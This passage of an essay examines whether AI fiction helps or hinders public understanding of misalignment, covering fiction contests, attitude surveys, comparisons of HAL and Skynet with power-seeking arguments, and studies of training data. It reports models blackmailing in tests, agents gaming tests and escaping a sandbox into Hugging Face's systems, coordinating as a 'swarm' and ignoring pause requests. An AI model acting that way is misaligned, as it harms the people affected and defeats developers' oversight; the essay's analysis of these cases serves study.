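Several organisations have paid for new fiction about AI, though most want to change how people feel about the future. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 in prizes for "worldbuilding", which means inventing a detailed, consistent fictional world. Entrants had to describe a good and plausible 2045 in which artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human at every task, had existed for five years or more. They submitted a year-by-year timeline, two short stories, a piece of art or music, and answers to questions such as how their world had kept the AI safe.

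Through its worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute wanted to get people to think more positively about the future. It also hoped to find policy ideas, new collaborators and better ways to talk about risk. It feared that vivid dystopias lead people to react to the possibility of disaster and ignore its probability. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, compared society to a parent. He said parents have to imagine what could hurt their children, but they won't be great parents if that is all they imagine.

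Some forum readers thought the contest would teach people the wrong things. One asked what would have happened if someone had requested optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and the vaccines better, and policies based on their stories would have failed. Similarly, a writer who needs a happy 2045 can assume that AI is easy to control. The question about safety discourages this, since every entrant has to answer it, but mainly the entrants learn from the exercise. There were 352 of them, in 144 teams from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*.

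The Future of Life Institute's later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), was much closer to the misalignment arguments. It asked for creative work explaining what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity, and drew more than 180 entries. The $20,000 grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, in which television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a PhD in machine learning helps them work out how and why it might become a villain. The film begins with the villain viewers expect, and its characters then argue their way towards a better account, which is nearly the method Yglesias recommended.

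The *AI Fables* contest of 2023 asked for short stories that would help readers understand particular ideas about AI risk. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 submissions. Richard Ngo won with "The King and the Golem", a story about how hard it is to establish that anything deserves trust. A past winner of similar contests had warned the organisers that even the best entries tend to have few readers outside the group that commissioned them.

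Funding to reach a wide audience has gone to optimistic fiction instead. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Diamandis, founder of the prize organisation XPRIZE, is tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and launched a $3.5 million competition for hopeful science fiction with Google's backing. *The Gifted*, chosen from more than 2,500 entries, won $100,000 and $2.5 million towards a feature film, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026). In the story, an eleven-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and something emerges across the town's networks that quietly looks after everyone. At least in outline, the plot assumes the system is kind, much as uprising stories assume hostility, and Google has an obvious interest in which kind of story people remember.

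The organisers of these projects publish counts of entries, countries and prizes, but no measurements of what audiences learned. The nearest thing to a comprehension result for *Superintelligence Imagined* comes from one of its nine judges, who enjoyed playing *Ctrl+Cmd*, a game about running an AI company, but said it left him "confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms". A proper test would cost little compared with the prizes. The institute could show *Writing Doom* to one group and a plain lecture to another, then ask both what might go wrong when a hospital orders an AI system to shorten its waiting list.

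## The case that fiction makes little difference, and the surveys behind it

Kelsey Piper and skluug disagree about whether the *Terminator* films do harm or good, but both assume that the films change what people think about AI. Perhaps the films have little effect, and people mention them simply because everyone knows them. In that case, experts gain very little by either avoiding or embracing the word "Terminator".

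Most of the evidence for this view comes from surveys, some of which randomly assign people different versions of a question. Nearly all the surveys measure concern about a technology or support for it, and most predate ChatGPT.

### What people do with films in conversation

Scientists have blamed fiction for public fears of many technologies besides AI. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, studied how people use fiction by listening to 133 people in 20 discussion groups across England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules). Participants mentioned more than 40 books and films in total.

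People worried least about nanotechnology, the technology they linked most closely to fiction, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fiction caused the fear. Some knew of it only from series like *Star Trek* and *Red Dwarf*, and they mostly found it promising. GM crops caused the most unease, although people could hardly think of a story about them, and a few mentioned *Jack and the Beanstalk*. People objected to the power of companies like Monsanto, remembered the BSE ("mad cow") crisis and felt that nobody had asked them.

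A comparison of three technologies shows that a technology can become unpopular with almost no influence from Hollywood. It can't show that films have no effect, because the technologies differ in other ways (people eat GM crops, for example).

The participants also knew how films work. One pointed out that a film in which all the clones were nice people would flop. When they took a fictional warning seriously, they supported it with real events, such as the thalidomide disaster or the building of the nuclear bomb. They were less strict with fictional hopes. Several people thought that other inventions from *Star Trek* might arrive because the show had flip phones before they were sold. A surprising number looked forward to no longer having to park.

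Only one of the 20 groups confused fact with fiction in the way scientists complain about. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it involved plant stems. They had learned about cloning from films, and believed that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. After the researcher explained the science, they decided films had misled them and asked for scientists to educate them.

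This group is an awkward exception because its result is the closest in the study to a measure of comprehension. Films seem to have taught these people what cloning was because nothing else had. Many people may be in the same position with misalignment, since they have heard of *The Terminator* but never of specification gaming. One group is weak evidence, but it suggests that fiction matters most to people who have no other information.

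Most participants said films didn't influence them, though some thought films might influence children. Hughes and Kitzinger are wary of taking these answers at face value. People who claim to believe nothing in the newspapers often go on to base arguments on what they read there, and saying "it's only a film" is also a way to sound sensible in front of strangers. Besides, the influence Eliezer Yudkowsky describes doesn't depend on believing the films. People can't report an influence they don't notice, so testing for it calls for an experiment.

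Jenny Kitzinger went on to argue, in a 2010 article on the "sci-fi alibi", that scientists blame science fiction when the public worries about a technology, which spares them from answering the worry. The same scientists are happy for fiction to inspire engineers. Kitzinger drew on interviews with scientists and policymakers, as well as documents and media coverage. Pintér (2026) summarises her article in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a review of research on fictional AI and robots.

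Her argument is a reason not to treat the number of times films are mentioned as a measure of their influence. An article on Policy Forum similarly argues that people who bring up *Frankenstein* or *Brave New World* in debates about biotechnology may be using the story to express a concern they already have, based on science's real failures. In British arguments about embryo research in the 1990s, scientists and the politicians on their side invoked these stories more often than their opponents did.

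### "Killer robots" and a thousand Americans

The best-known experiment on this question is a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A group of non-governmental organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that year to seek a ban on these weapons, and critics accused it of using a science-fiction name to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used the survey to test that accusation.

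Opposition was high to begin with. Carpenter's article for openDemocracy, *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, reports that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, most of them strongly, and that 53% supported the campaign for a ban. Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, adds that people with military connections were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops, who presumably understand what weapons do without relying on films, were the most opposed.

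Carpenter gave half the sample a question in dry military language and the other half a question about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign, used either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that there was almost no difference between the versions. One reader worried instead that "killer robots" sounds like something from a comic book and would make people take the issue less seriously. Carpenter had also wanted to test this possibility, and found no sign of it.

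Opposite reactions to the label could still have cancelled each other out. A modest effect could also have gone undetected, because with 500 people answering each version, chance alone can easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018, which they describe in an article for Good Authority. The survey had also asked people which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about weapons, and half after. On average, being reminded of the films first had no significant effect on how dangerous the weapons seemed. If Yudkowsky is right, it should have made them seem more dangerous.

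Young and Carpenter did find that the heaviest viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they had just been reminded of the films. The type of story seems to have mattered as well. According to Pintér, people who had seen frightening series such as the *Terminator* films were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had seen hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

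The effect of the reminder on these fans is better evidence than the gap between fans and everyone else, because the reminder was assigned at random and being a fan was not. The effect is still hard to interpret. Fans may have more frightening scenes to recall, or ticking off a long list of films may prompt them to answer as fans. They were also a small part of the sample, which makes the result more likely to be a fluke.

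Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose autonomous weapons because of what the weapons do. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

The experiment is strong evidence against the campaign's critics, who thought a name could frighten the public, but much weaker evidence about the films themselves. By 2013 *The Terminator* was nearly thirty years old, and people who had never watched it still knew that the robots turn on humanity. If the story has already affected almost everyone, reminding half of the participants of it will change little, and comparing viewers with non-viewers will show little difference. The study's results are therefore compatible with the view that Hollywood is to blame for public fear.

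### The Delaware survey

Researchers at the University of Delaware asked about AI itself. NORC, a research organisation, interviewed 1,936 American adults for them between 17 and 27 March 2020. The university announced that 67% of people who often watch science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who don't watch it. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating, given how badly AI behaves in the films.

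According to the announcement, 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa wanted more AI development, compared with 51% of people who didn't, which is also a gap of twelve points. The gaps are more likely to match because people who enjoy technology tend to buy the gadgets, watch the films and support the research than because using Siri has the same effect as watching *The Matrix*.

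A later analysis of the same survey supports the same conclusion. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) combined answers to three questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a score from 0 to 4 for support. Watching science fiction no longer had a statistically significant link with support for AI after they controlled for other differences between people, including education, income, gender, reliance on technology and how often they followed technology news.

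Respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about artificial intelligence. Only 11% named something from science fiction. Thirty-five people, fewer than 2% of the sample, mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, while 45 mentioned Alexa. Another 13% described a danger, such as machines taking over, surveillance or lost jobs, but frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to do so. People who named a film supported AI about as much as people who didn't.

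These answers were often a single word, which limits what anyone can infer from them. The most common answer was "robots", from 554 people. Brewer and colleagues counted it as a general comment about technology. But in 2020 the AI that most people could use was a voice assistant on a phone or speaker, so some of those 554 people may well have been picturing a robot from a film.

The same survey contained an experiment with pictures. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave everyone a short definition of AI. At random, they added a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences or neither. They also showed people one of three sets of pictures, or none:

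- an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo
- two friendly-looking household robots
- a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. People who saw the Terminator beside a neutral definition of AI weren't noticeably more hostile to AI. The sentences had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 out of 4 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the alarming one. Across the combinations, support ranged from 2.22, when the alarming sentence came with the Terminator and Ultron, to 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with the speaker and the Siri logo. The combination of words and pictures accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

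Pictures of armed robots above articles about AI may therefore have done less damage than the Future of Life Institute feared, at least to readers of a calm article. But people in the experiment saw the pictures once, next to a sentence or two, and gave their opinion immediately. A reader who sees the same robot above every article for ten years might react differently. The experiment also measured only support for AI, and a picture of a Terminator could leave that unchanged but still give someone the wrong idea of how an AI might become dangerous.

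NORC interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020, so Brewer and colleagues could see whose opinions had changed. Watching science fiction in March did not predict any overall change in support for AI by the autumn. Fans did diverge from one another, however, depending on what else they did:

| Type of person | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
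| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

The numbers are the levels of support, out of 4, that a statistical model predicts for the autumn. Fans were much keener on AI than non-viewers among people who followed technology news, but much less keen than non-viewers among people who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues.

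Brewer and colleagues had expected the pattern for news. Most coverage of AI at the time was favourable, so it may have encouraged fans to take the friendly machines in fiction seriously and discount the hostile ones. They had made no prediction about conversation, but suggest that hostile machines are more fun to talk about and that talking about them reinforces people's doubts. However, nobody recorded the conversations, and the question was about new technology in general, not films or AI specifically.

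The differences in the table look large because they compare people at opposite extremes. Across the whole sample, adding the three combinations of habits that the researchers tested to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's opinions. If fiction pushes some people towards AI and others away from it, the effect is weak for most of them.

### Why fans look both hostile and favourable

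Two more surveys sharpen the disagreement about fans. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015 and published the results in 2017. Pintér reports that about 26% had a moderate or high level of fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after Liang and Lee controlled for characteristics such as age. The link was moderate, and it is the best support in these surveys for the claim that films make the public fearful.

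*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) reports a 2010 survey of 287 people, who were asked which of twelve robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. People who had seen more of the films felt more positive about robots, whether the robots in them were kind or murderous. Seeing any one of three films with likeable robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, was also weakly associated with warmer attitudes. Seeing *The Terminator* or *2001* was not associated with warmer or colder attitudes.

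The findings conflict partly because the researchers asked about different things. Liang and Lee asked about fear, Young and Carpenter about machines that decide whom to kill, and the Delaware team about developing and funding AI. Someone who loves *Star Trek* might want a talking computer, dread an armed robot and admit to being a little afraid of both. The same views would make her look hostile in two of the surveys and favourable in the third.

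The researchers also defined fans differently. Young and Carpenter counted the popular films and series that people had seen, and Riek and colleagues used a list of twelve films about robots. The Delaware team and Liang and Lee asked how often people watched science fiction, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The surveys may therefore have counted different kinds of people as fans, such as someone who watches *Star Wars* every week and someone who has seen every film about a robot uprising.

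The more serious problem is that people choose what to watch. Suppose that films have no effect on anyone's opinion of AI. People who love technology would still watch more science fiction than average, so a survey would find that viewers of science fiction like AI. People who already distrust machines might prefer stories in which machines turn nasty, so a survey about those stories would find that their viewers fear AI. Researchers call this self-selection, and it can produce either result or both.

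Riek and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. Their recruitment made this problem worse, because 132 of the 287 participants came from a London event where the audience dressed up and explored film sets before watching *Blade Runner*.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing viewers and non-viewers who are otherwise similar, as the Delaware team did with education, income and other factors. However, they can adjust only for what they have measured. Liang and Lee adjusted for demographic differences, but two people of the same age, sex and education can still feel very differently about machines.

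A correlation doesn't show direction either. Someone worried by an article about AI may then go looking for films about it. The second round of Delaware interviews deals with this better than a single survey can, because the researchers asked people what they watched and thought in March and again in the autumn. But six months is short compared with a lifetime of watching films, and if *The Terminator* changed someone's mind in 1984, his answers in March already reflected that change.

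In a survey of 1,015 American adults conducted in February 2024 and published in 2025, frequent viewers of science fiction were more in favour of developing two speculative technologies, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. They were more supportive of mind uploading despite frightening stories about it, such as those in the series *Black Mirror* in which uploaded minds are trapped as servants and tortured. One theory is that even a horror story makes an invention seem possible and exciting. Self-selection would explain the result just as well, since people who dream of living on Mars probably watch films about it.

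None of these questions reveals whether fans understand misalignment better or worse than other people.

The most direct test of a film's influence would be to show it to people and see whether their views change, but researchers have rarely done this well. Pintér describes a 2024 study by Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought that a technological takeover was realistic, but Pintér points out that nobody knows what they thought beforehand. He also finds few experiments that measure how fiction changes attitudes, and no long-term studies of the effects.

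### Surveys from before ChatGPT

Nobody who answered the surveys by Riek and colleagues (2010), Young and Carpenter (2013), Liang and Lee (2015) and the Delaware team (2020) had used a capable chatbot. Even in 2020, only 27% of Americans in the Delaware survey said they had heard a lot about AI. The February 2024 survey came after ChatGPT, but its questions were about uploaded minds and distant planets.

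Using real AI may make films matter even less. Pintér describes a 2013 study in which Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues introduced people to a robot designed for city streets. The participants' hopes and fears came partly from films, but they adjusted them after meeting the robot. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails has a similar chance to revise expectations that came from characters like HAL.

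But familiarity with AI could also make some of the films more convincing. A person who asked Alexa to set a timer in 2020 had no reason to think of HAL, but a programmer whose agent has just edited the schedule to keep its own session running might see the resemblance at once.

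## How closely well-known stories match the arguments

A programmer who thinks of HAL when her AI agent extends its own session has noticed a real likeness, but the film could still mislead her about why the agent did it and what it might do next. We can check this by comparing the film's plot with the misalignment argument, without a survey.

### Wishes granted to the letter

The stories that most closely match specification gaming don't involve computers. King Midas asks for gold but doesn't specify that he still wants to be able to eat, because that seems too obvious to mention. The sorcerer's apprentice tells a broom to fetch water but doesn't say how much. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI risk, groups both tales with stories about genies and golems, and uses them to illustrate how hard it is to include everything people care about in one instruction.

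In both tales, things go wrong without a villain. The broom story also matches the argument about persistence. The broom keeps carrying water after the tub is full because its orders don't mention a full tub, and when the apprentice splits it with an axe, both halves get up and continue.

But both tales leave out learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and keeps whatever raises its score, which may be something its makers never imagined. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose score depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was learning to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and scored points for the height of the red brick. It stood the brick on end and let it fall. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing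 agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

In a version of Midas closer to these cases, a king would pay his treasurer by the weight of the treasury. After months of trying things, the treasurer would find that leaning on the scales works best, and the king would end up with a high recorded weight and no gold. This kind of failure is harder to predict than Midas's. Hardly anyone who heard about the tomatoes would have guessed the use of the bucket, whereas anyone who hears Midas's wish can guess that he won't be able to eat.

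The fables don't cover goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the score was sensible. In Thorstad's example, an agent learned to open chests with keys but came to treat the keys themselves as the goal. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The usual moral of these tales is to word wishes carefully. That is decent advice, since a single sentence in the instructions changed how often Vaid's coding agents cheated. But it assumes that the wish-granter doesn't understand what the wisher meant, and current models usually do. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. AISafety.info notes that researchers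 still disagree about whether such understanding makes this kind of failure less likely.

A case from OpenAI's training suggests that understanding isn't enough. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software package got hold of the original and copied it into its answer. According to OpenAI, the agent first asked in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, then continued, "We just need solve. Fine." The broom in the story never considers whether what it is doing is allowed, so a person who knew only the fables would look for the fault in the wording of the task.

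### Skynet, HAL and the argument about power

The argument that people use Skynet and HAL to illustrate has more steps than either film. Thorstad sets out a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own in pursuit of goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
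3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

The third and fourth steps depend on the claim that power is an instrumental goal.

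A few lines of dialogue in *Terminator 2* cover most of the argument. The American military hands its defences to Skynet, which learns very fast and becomes self-aware. Its frightened operators try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. The film leaves out the third step, which is the one alignment researchers mainly work on. Nobody explains what Skynet's training had rewarded or why its builders didn't notice a problem, and the only explanation offered is that Skynet became self-aware.

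skluug is right that Skynet acts in self-defence and not from hatred. In the argument, though, an agent protects itself because it has a job to finish, while the Skynet of the second film seems to want to live. The first film is closer. A soldier from the future says that the network came to see all people as a threat, not just those on the other side. That resembles the agent with the keys, since a system built to fight enemies has learned to count everyone as one.

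HAL illustrates the argument better than Skynet does. It has a task, learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and tells one of them that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. The argument predicts this reasoning, and HAL shows no interest in ruling anything beyond the ship. But HAL pleads and says it is afraid as the surviving astronaut disconnects it, so a viewer can easily take the killings for the act of a frightened person. Because HAL's story takes place on one spacecraft, the film also doesn't illustrate the fifth and sixth steps.

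In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies in roughly HAL's position, using invented scenarios that threatened their goals or their existence. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that some models blackmailed people, at rates as high as 96%, and some lied or tried to steal corporate secrets. The match with *2001* is close because both involve an assigned goal, a threat of shutdown and harm to the person responsible for the threat.

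Thorstad doesn't dispute that power would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. In June 2026, he criticized the slide from this to two much stronger claims: that a wide range of agents will actually pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. His point about shutdown, that an agent may have more than one goal, also applies here. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. Very few people rob banks, and even fewer try to take over the world.

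Defenders of the argument usually fill the gap by saying that the agents will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that the word is too broad, since even an agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned. To threaten everyone, an agent would have to care far too little about humanity losing power, or value its own goal so highly that enough success would outweigh any such loss. He thinks that none of the known failures comes close to this, and that many of them, like the agent with the keys, involve very simple systems.

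His evidence from GPT-4o is weaker than his logic. What a model says in a chat is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent, as Anthropic discovered with its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4, released in 2025, consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but the same model sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests where it could act. This supports the claim that agents will pursue power or survival at some cost to others. It doesn't support the last claim, about permanent loss of control, which *The Terminator* takes as its starting point.

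### The failure that makes a poor film

Terry Gilliam's *Brazil* (1985) may be the closest well-known film to mundane failure, though it has no AI. A fly falls into a printer and changes one letter of a surname, and the police take away the wrong man, who dies in custody. The cause is trivial, nobody intends the harm, and officials in each office treat the paperwork as somebody else's problem. But the film is set in a police state, so viewers reasonably blame the state and overlook the printing error.

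*2001* also seems to include a mundane failure. HAL reports that part of the ship's antenna system is about to break, but the astronauts can find nothing wrong with it. This would be a routine technical problem in an ordinary workplace, but in the film it is the first sign that HAL can't be trusted, and people soon start dying.

Hermann (2023) explains why films go this way. Writers start with a wish to tell a dramatic story, not with AI itself, and such a story calls for particular kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots or all-powerful systems. A bug that gets prices wrong on 29 February offers little drama because it has no motive or face, the customers it overcharges never meet, and an engineer finds it by reading a log.

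Popular films support this. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, reviewed nine feature films, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. In these films, rebellious AI is associated with independent, general intelligence and a high level of violence. When the AI has a role in care or management, the films tend to limit the violence and move from threat towards coexistence. A merely faulty system fits neither kind of plot well, because these plots need either a rebel competent enough to be frightening or a companion who is good company. Nine films are too few to represent cinema, but audiences are likely to know films with that many votes.

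SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a larger study of Western films from the 1970s to the 2010s. The study found the three kinds of story named in the article's title, with no separate category for error. The AI endangers the whole of society in 15 of the films and particular individuals in 14.

The blog essay *The Skynet Fallacy* makes the familiar complaint that such films distract people from dull systems, like a model trained on decades of unfair lending that quietly turns down mortgage applications. Whether or not films have that effect, the essay is right about the gap in the stories. Fiction has prepared people least for this failure, although it is the one of the three they are most likely to have met at work.

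### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real case to compare with all these stories. OpenAI published the fullest first-hand account on 26 August, the same day that the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research published a separate investigation.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, and had relaxed their usual safeguards for the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents hardly ever gave up. When they got stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, they looked for the answers outside their closed environment, first on the internet and then in Hugging Face's systems. They were supposed to be working separately, but they left messages for one another and shared what they found. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the unsolved 198. A research model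 that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this.

The agents were cheating on a test, so the incident was specification gaming on a very large scale. OpenAI (2026) first announced its part in the incident on 21 July, and wrote that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked how an answer had been reached, so some kept trying to break into Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and their scores didn't improve. The apprentice's broom, which keeps fetching water after the tub is full, is a surprisingly good match for what these agents did.

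Some agents also pursued instrumental goals. They stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". A commenter on AISafety.info's article had already suggested a film that fits this behaviour better than *The Terminator*. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), two defence computers exchange messages too fast for their makers to follow and decide to take over together.

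Unlike the computers in *Colossus*, the agents didn't agree on what to do. They ignored one another's requests to pause and interfered with one another's work. Several refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another stopped because it judged that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but when a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it resumed as if it had permission. It is hard to think of a film in which the uprising depends on one machine believing another's claim to be in charge.

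The refusals fit Thorstad's view that agents can have values that compete with their current goal. The agent that accepted the word "GO" shows how easily an agent can stop acting on those values.

There were also ordinary failures, mostly by people. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what they meant. The company monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. When it later ran the monitoring on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A screenwriter would probably leave these failures out, although they explain much of why the incident got so far.

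Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the Hugging Face incident the first real case of an AI system escaping its makers' control, which researchers had long feared. He also notes that the immediate consequences were limited, but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

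### Models trained on the stories

A model that behaves like HAL may have learned to do so from stories about HAL. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including film plots, novels and arguments about both. Its makers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. If testers tell the model that it is an AI and that somebody is about to shut it down, it may continue the scene the way such scenes usually go.

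If an AI blackmails someone in imitation of a film, the danger could be just as real, because the blackmail harms the victim either way. But the resemblance would no longer be evidence that the screenwriters had understood how machines would behave.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports the views of Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the question. Turner finds it suspicious that models misbehave so much like the AI in older blog posts and papers. The writers may have been right, researchers may look only for what they expect, or the writing may have caused the behaviour. Turner thinks the last mechanism is probably real but calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" for now. In one of the clearer cases of copying, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, and that character came from Anthropic's own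 published research rather than from fiction.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One version had ordinary web text. Another had text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The other two had ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

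The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered some of these situations but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

| Text about AI in training | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
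|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI evidently can affect how it answers, but the effect of reading about villains was modest. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the model choose the misaligned action six percentage points more often in situations the documents covered, and no more often in others. The increase took the rate from slightly under half to about half, which is what random choice would produce. After Tice and colleagues gave all four versions of the model the same assistant training, the version with the extra bad examples was less misaligned than the one with ordinary text. The good examples had a much larger effect that lasted through this training.

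The experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction either, because the filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories, and the invented documents ranged from textbook chapters to film plots. When the researchers tried stories alone, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were poor. They suggest this was because stories spend most of their words on scenery and plot, or because their model was too small to apply a story's lesson to a high-stakes decision. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are a simple test, that their models are far behind the leading ones, and that they left out some of the training that the leading companies use.

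Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presented the stories as the cause, but Kutasov and colleagues, who did the research, were more careful. They mainly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, and they think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In one of their tests, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

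That is good evidence that the treatment works, but weaker evidence about what caused the behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, named after the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it, gives two other explanations that fit the results. The model may have copied human blackmailers, or employees with a grudge, from stories that have nothing to do with AI. Or later training may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have suppressed the behaviour. The post also points out that the hyperstition theory is convenient for an AI company because it shifts some of the blame to novelists and critics.

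The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that the later stages of training matter much more than stories do. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often games its tests. Claude then gamed its tests more often, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that this is only partly reassuring, because further training protects a model only in the kinds of situation it covers.

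Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the blackmail than for the break-in at Hugging Face. The blackmail tests put a model under threat in a fictional scenario. In the break-in case, OpenAI found that agents had probed for hidden files and grading code increasingly often during a training run that fed into the model, and that the training had reinforced the habit. An agent can learn to cheat this way without having encountered stories like HAL's.

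## What studies show about comprehension

No published study appears to have tested whether people who know the films understand misalignment arguments better or worse than people who don't. Researchers would have to measure both which stories people know and whether those same people can apply an argument to a case they haven't met before, as the nurse did with the hospital waiting list. Many researchers have measured which stories people know, usually alongside their attitudes to AI, but hardly any have measured whether people can apply the arguments. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) systematically reviews research on fiction and AI, but its subject is how the public perceives AI.

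There is evidence on neighbouring questions, though, and some of it is good.

### What people say AI is

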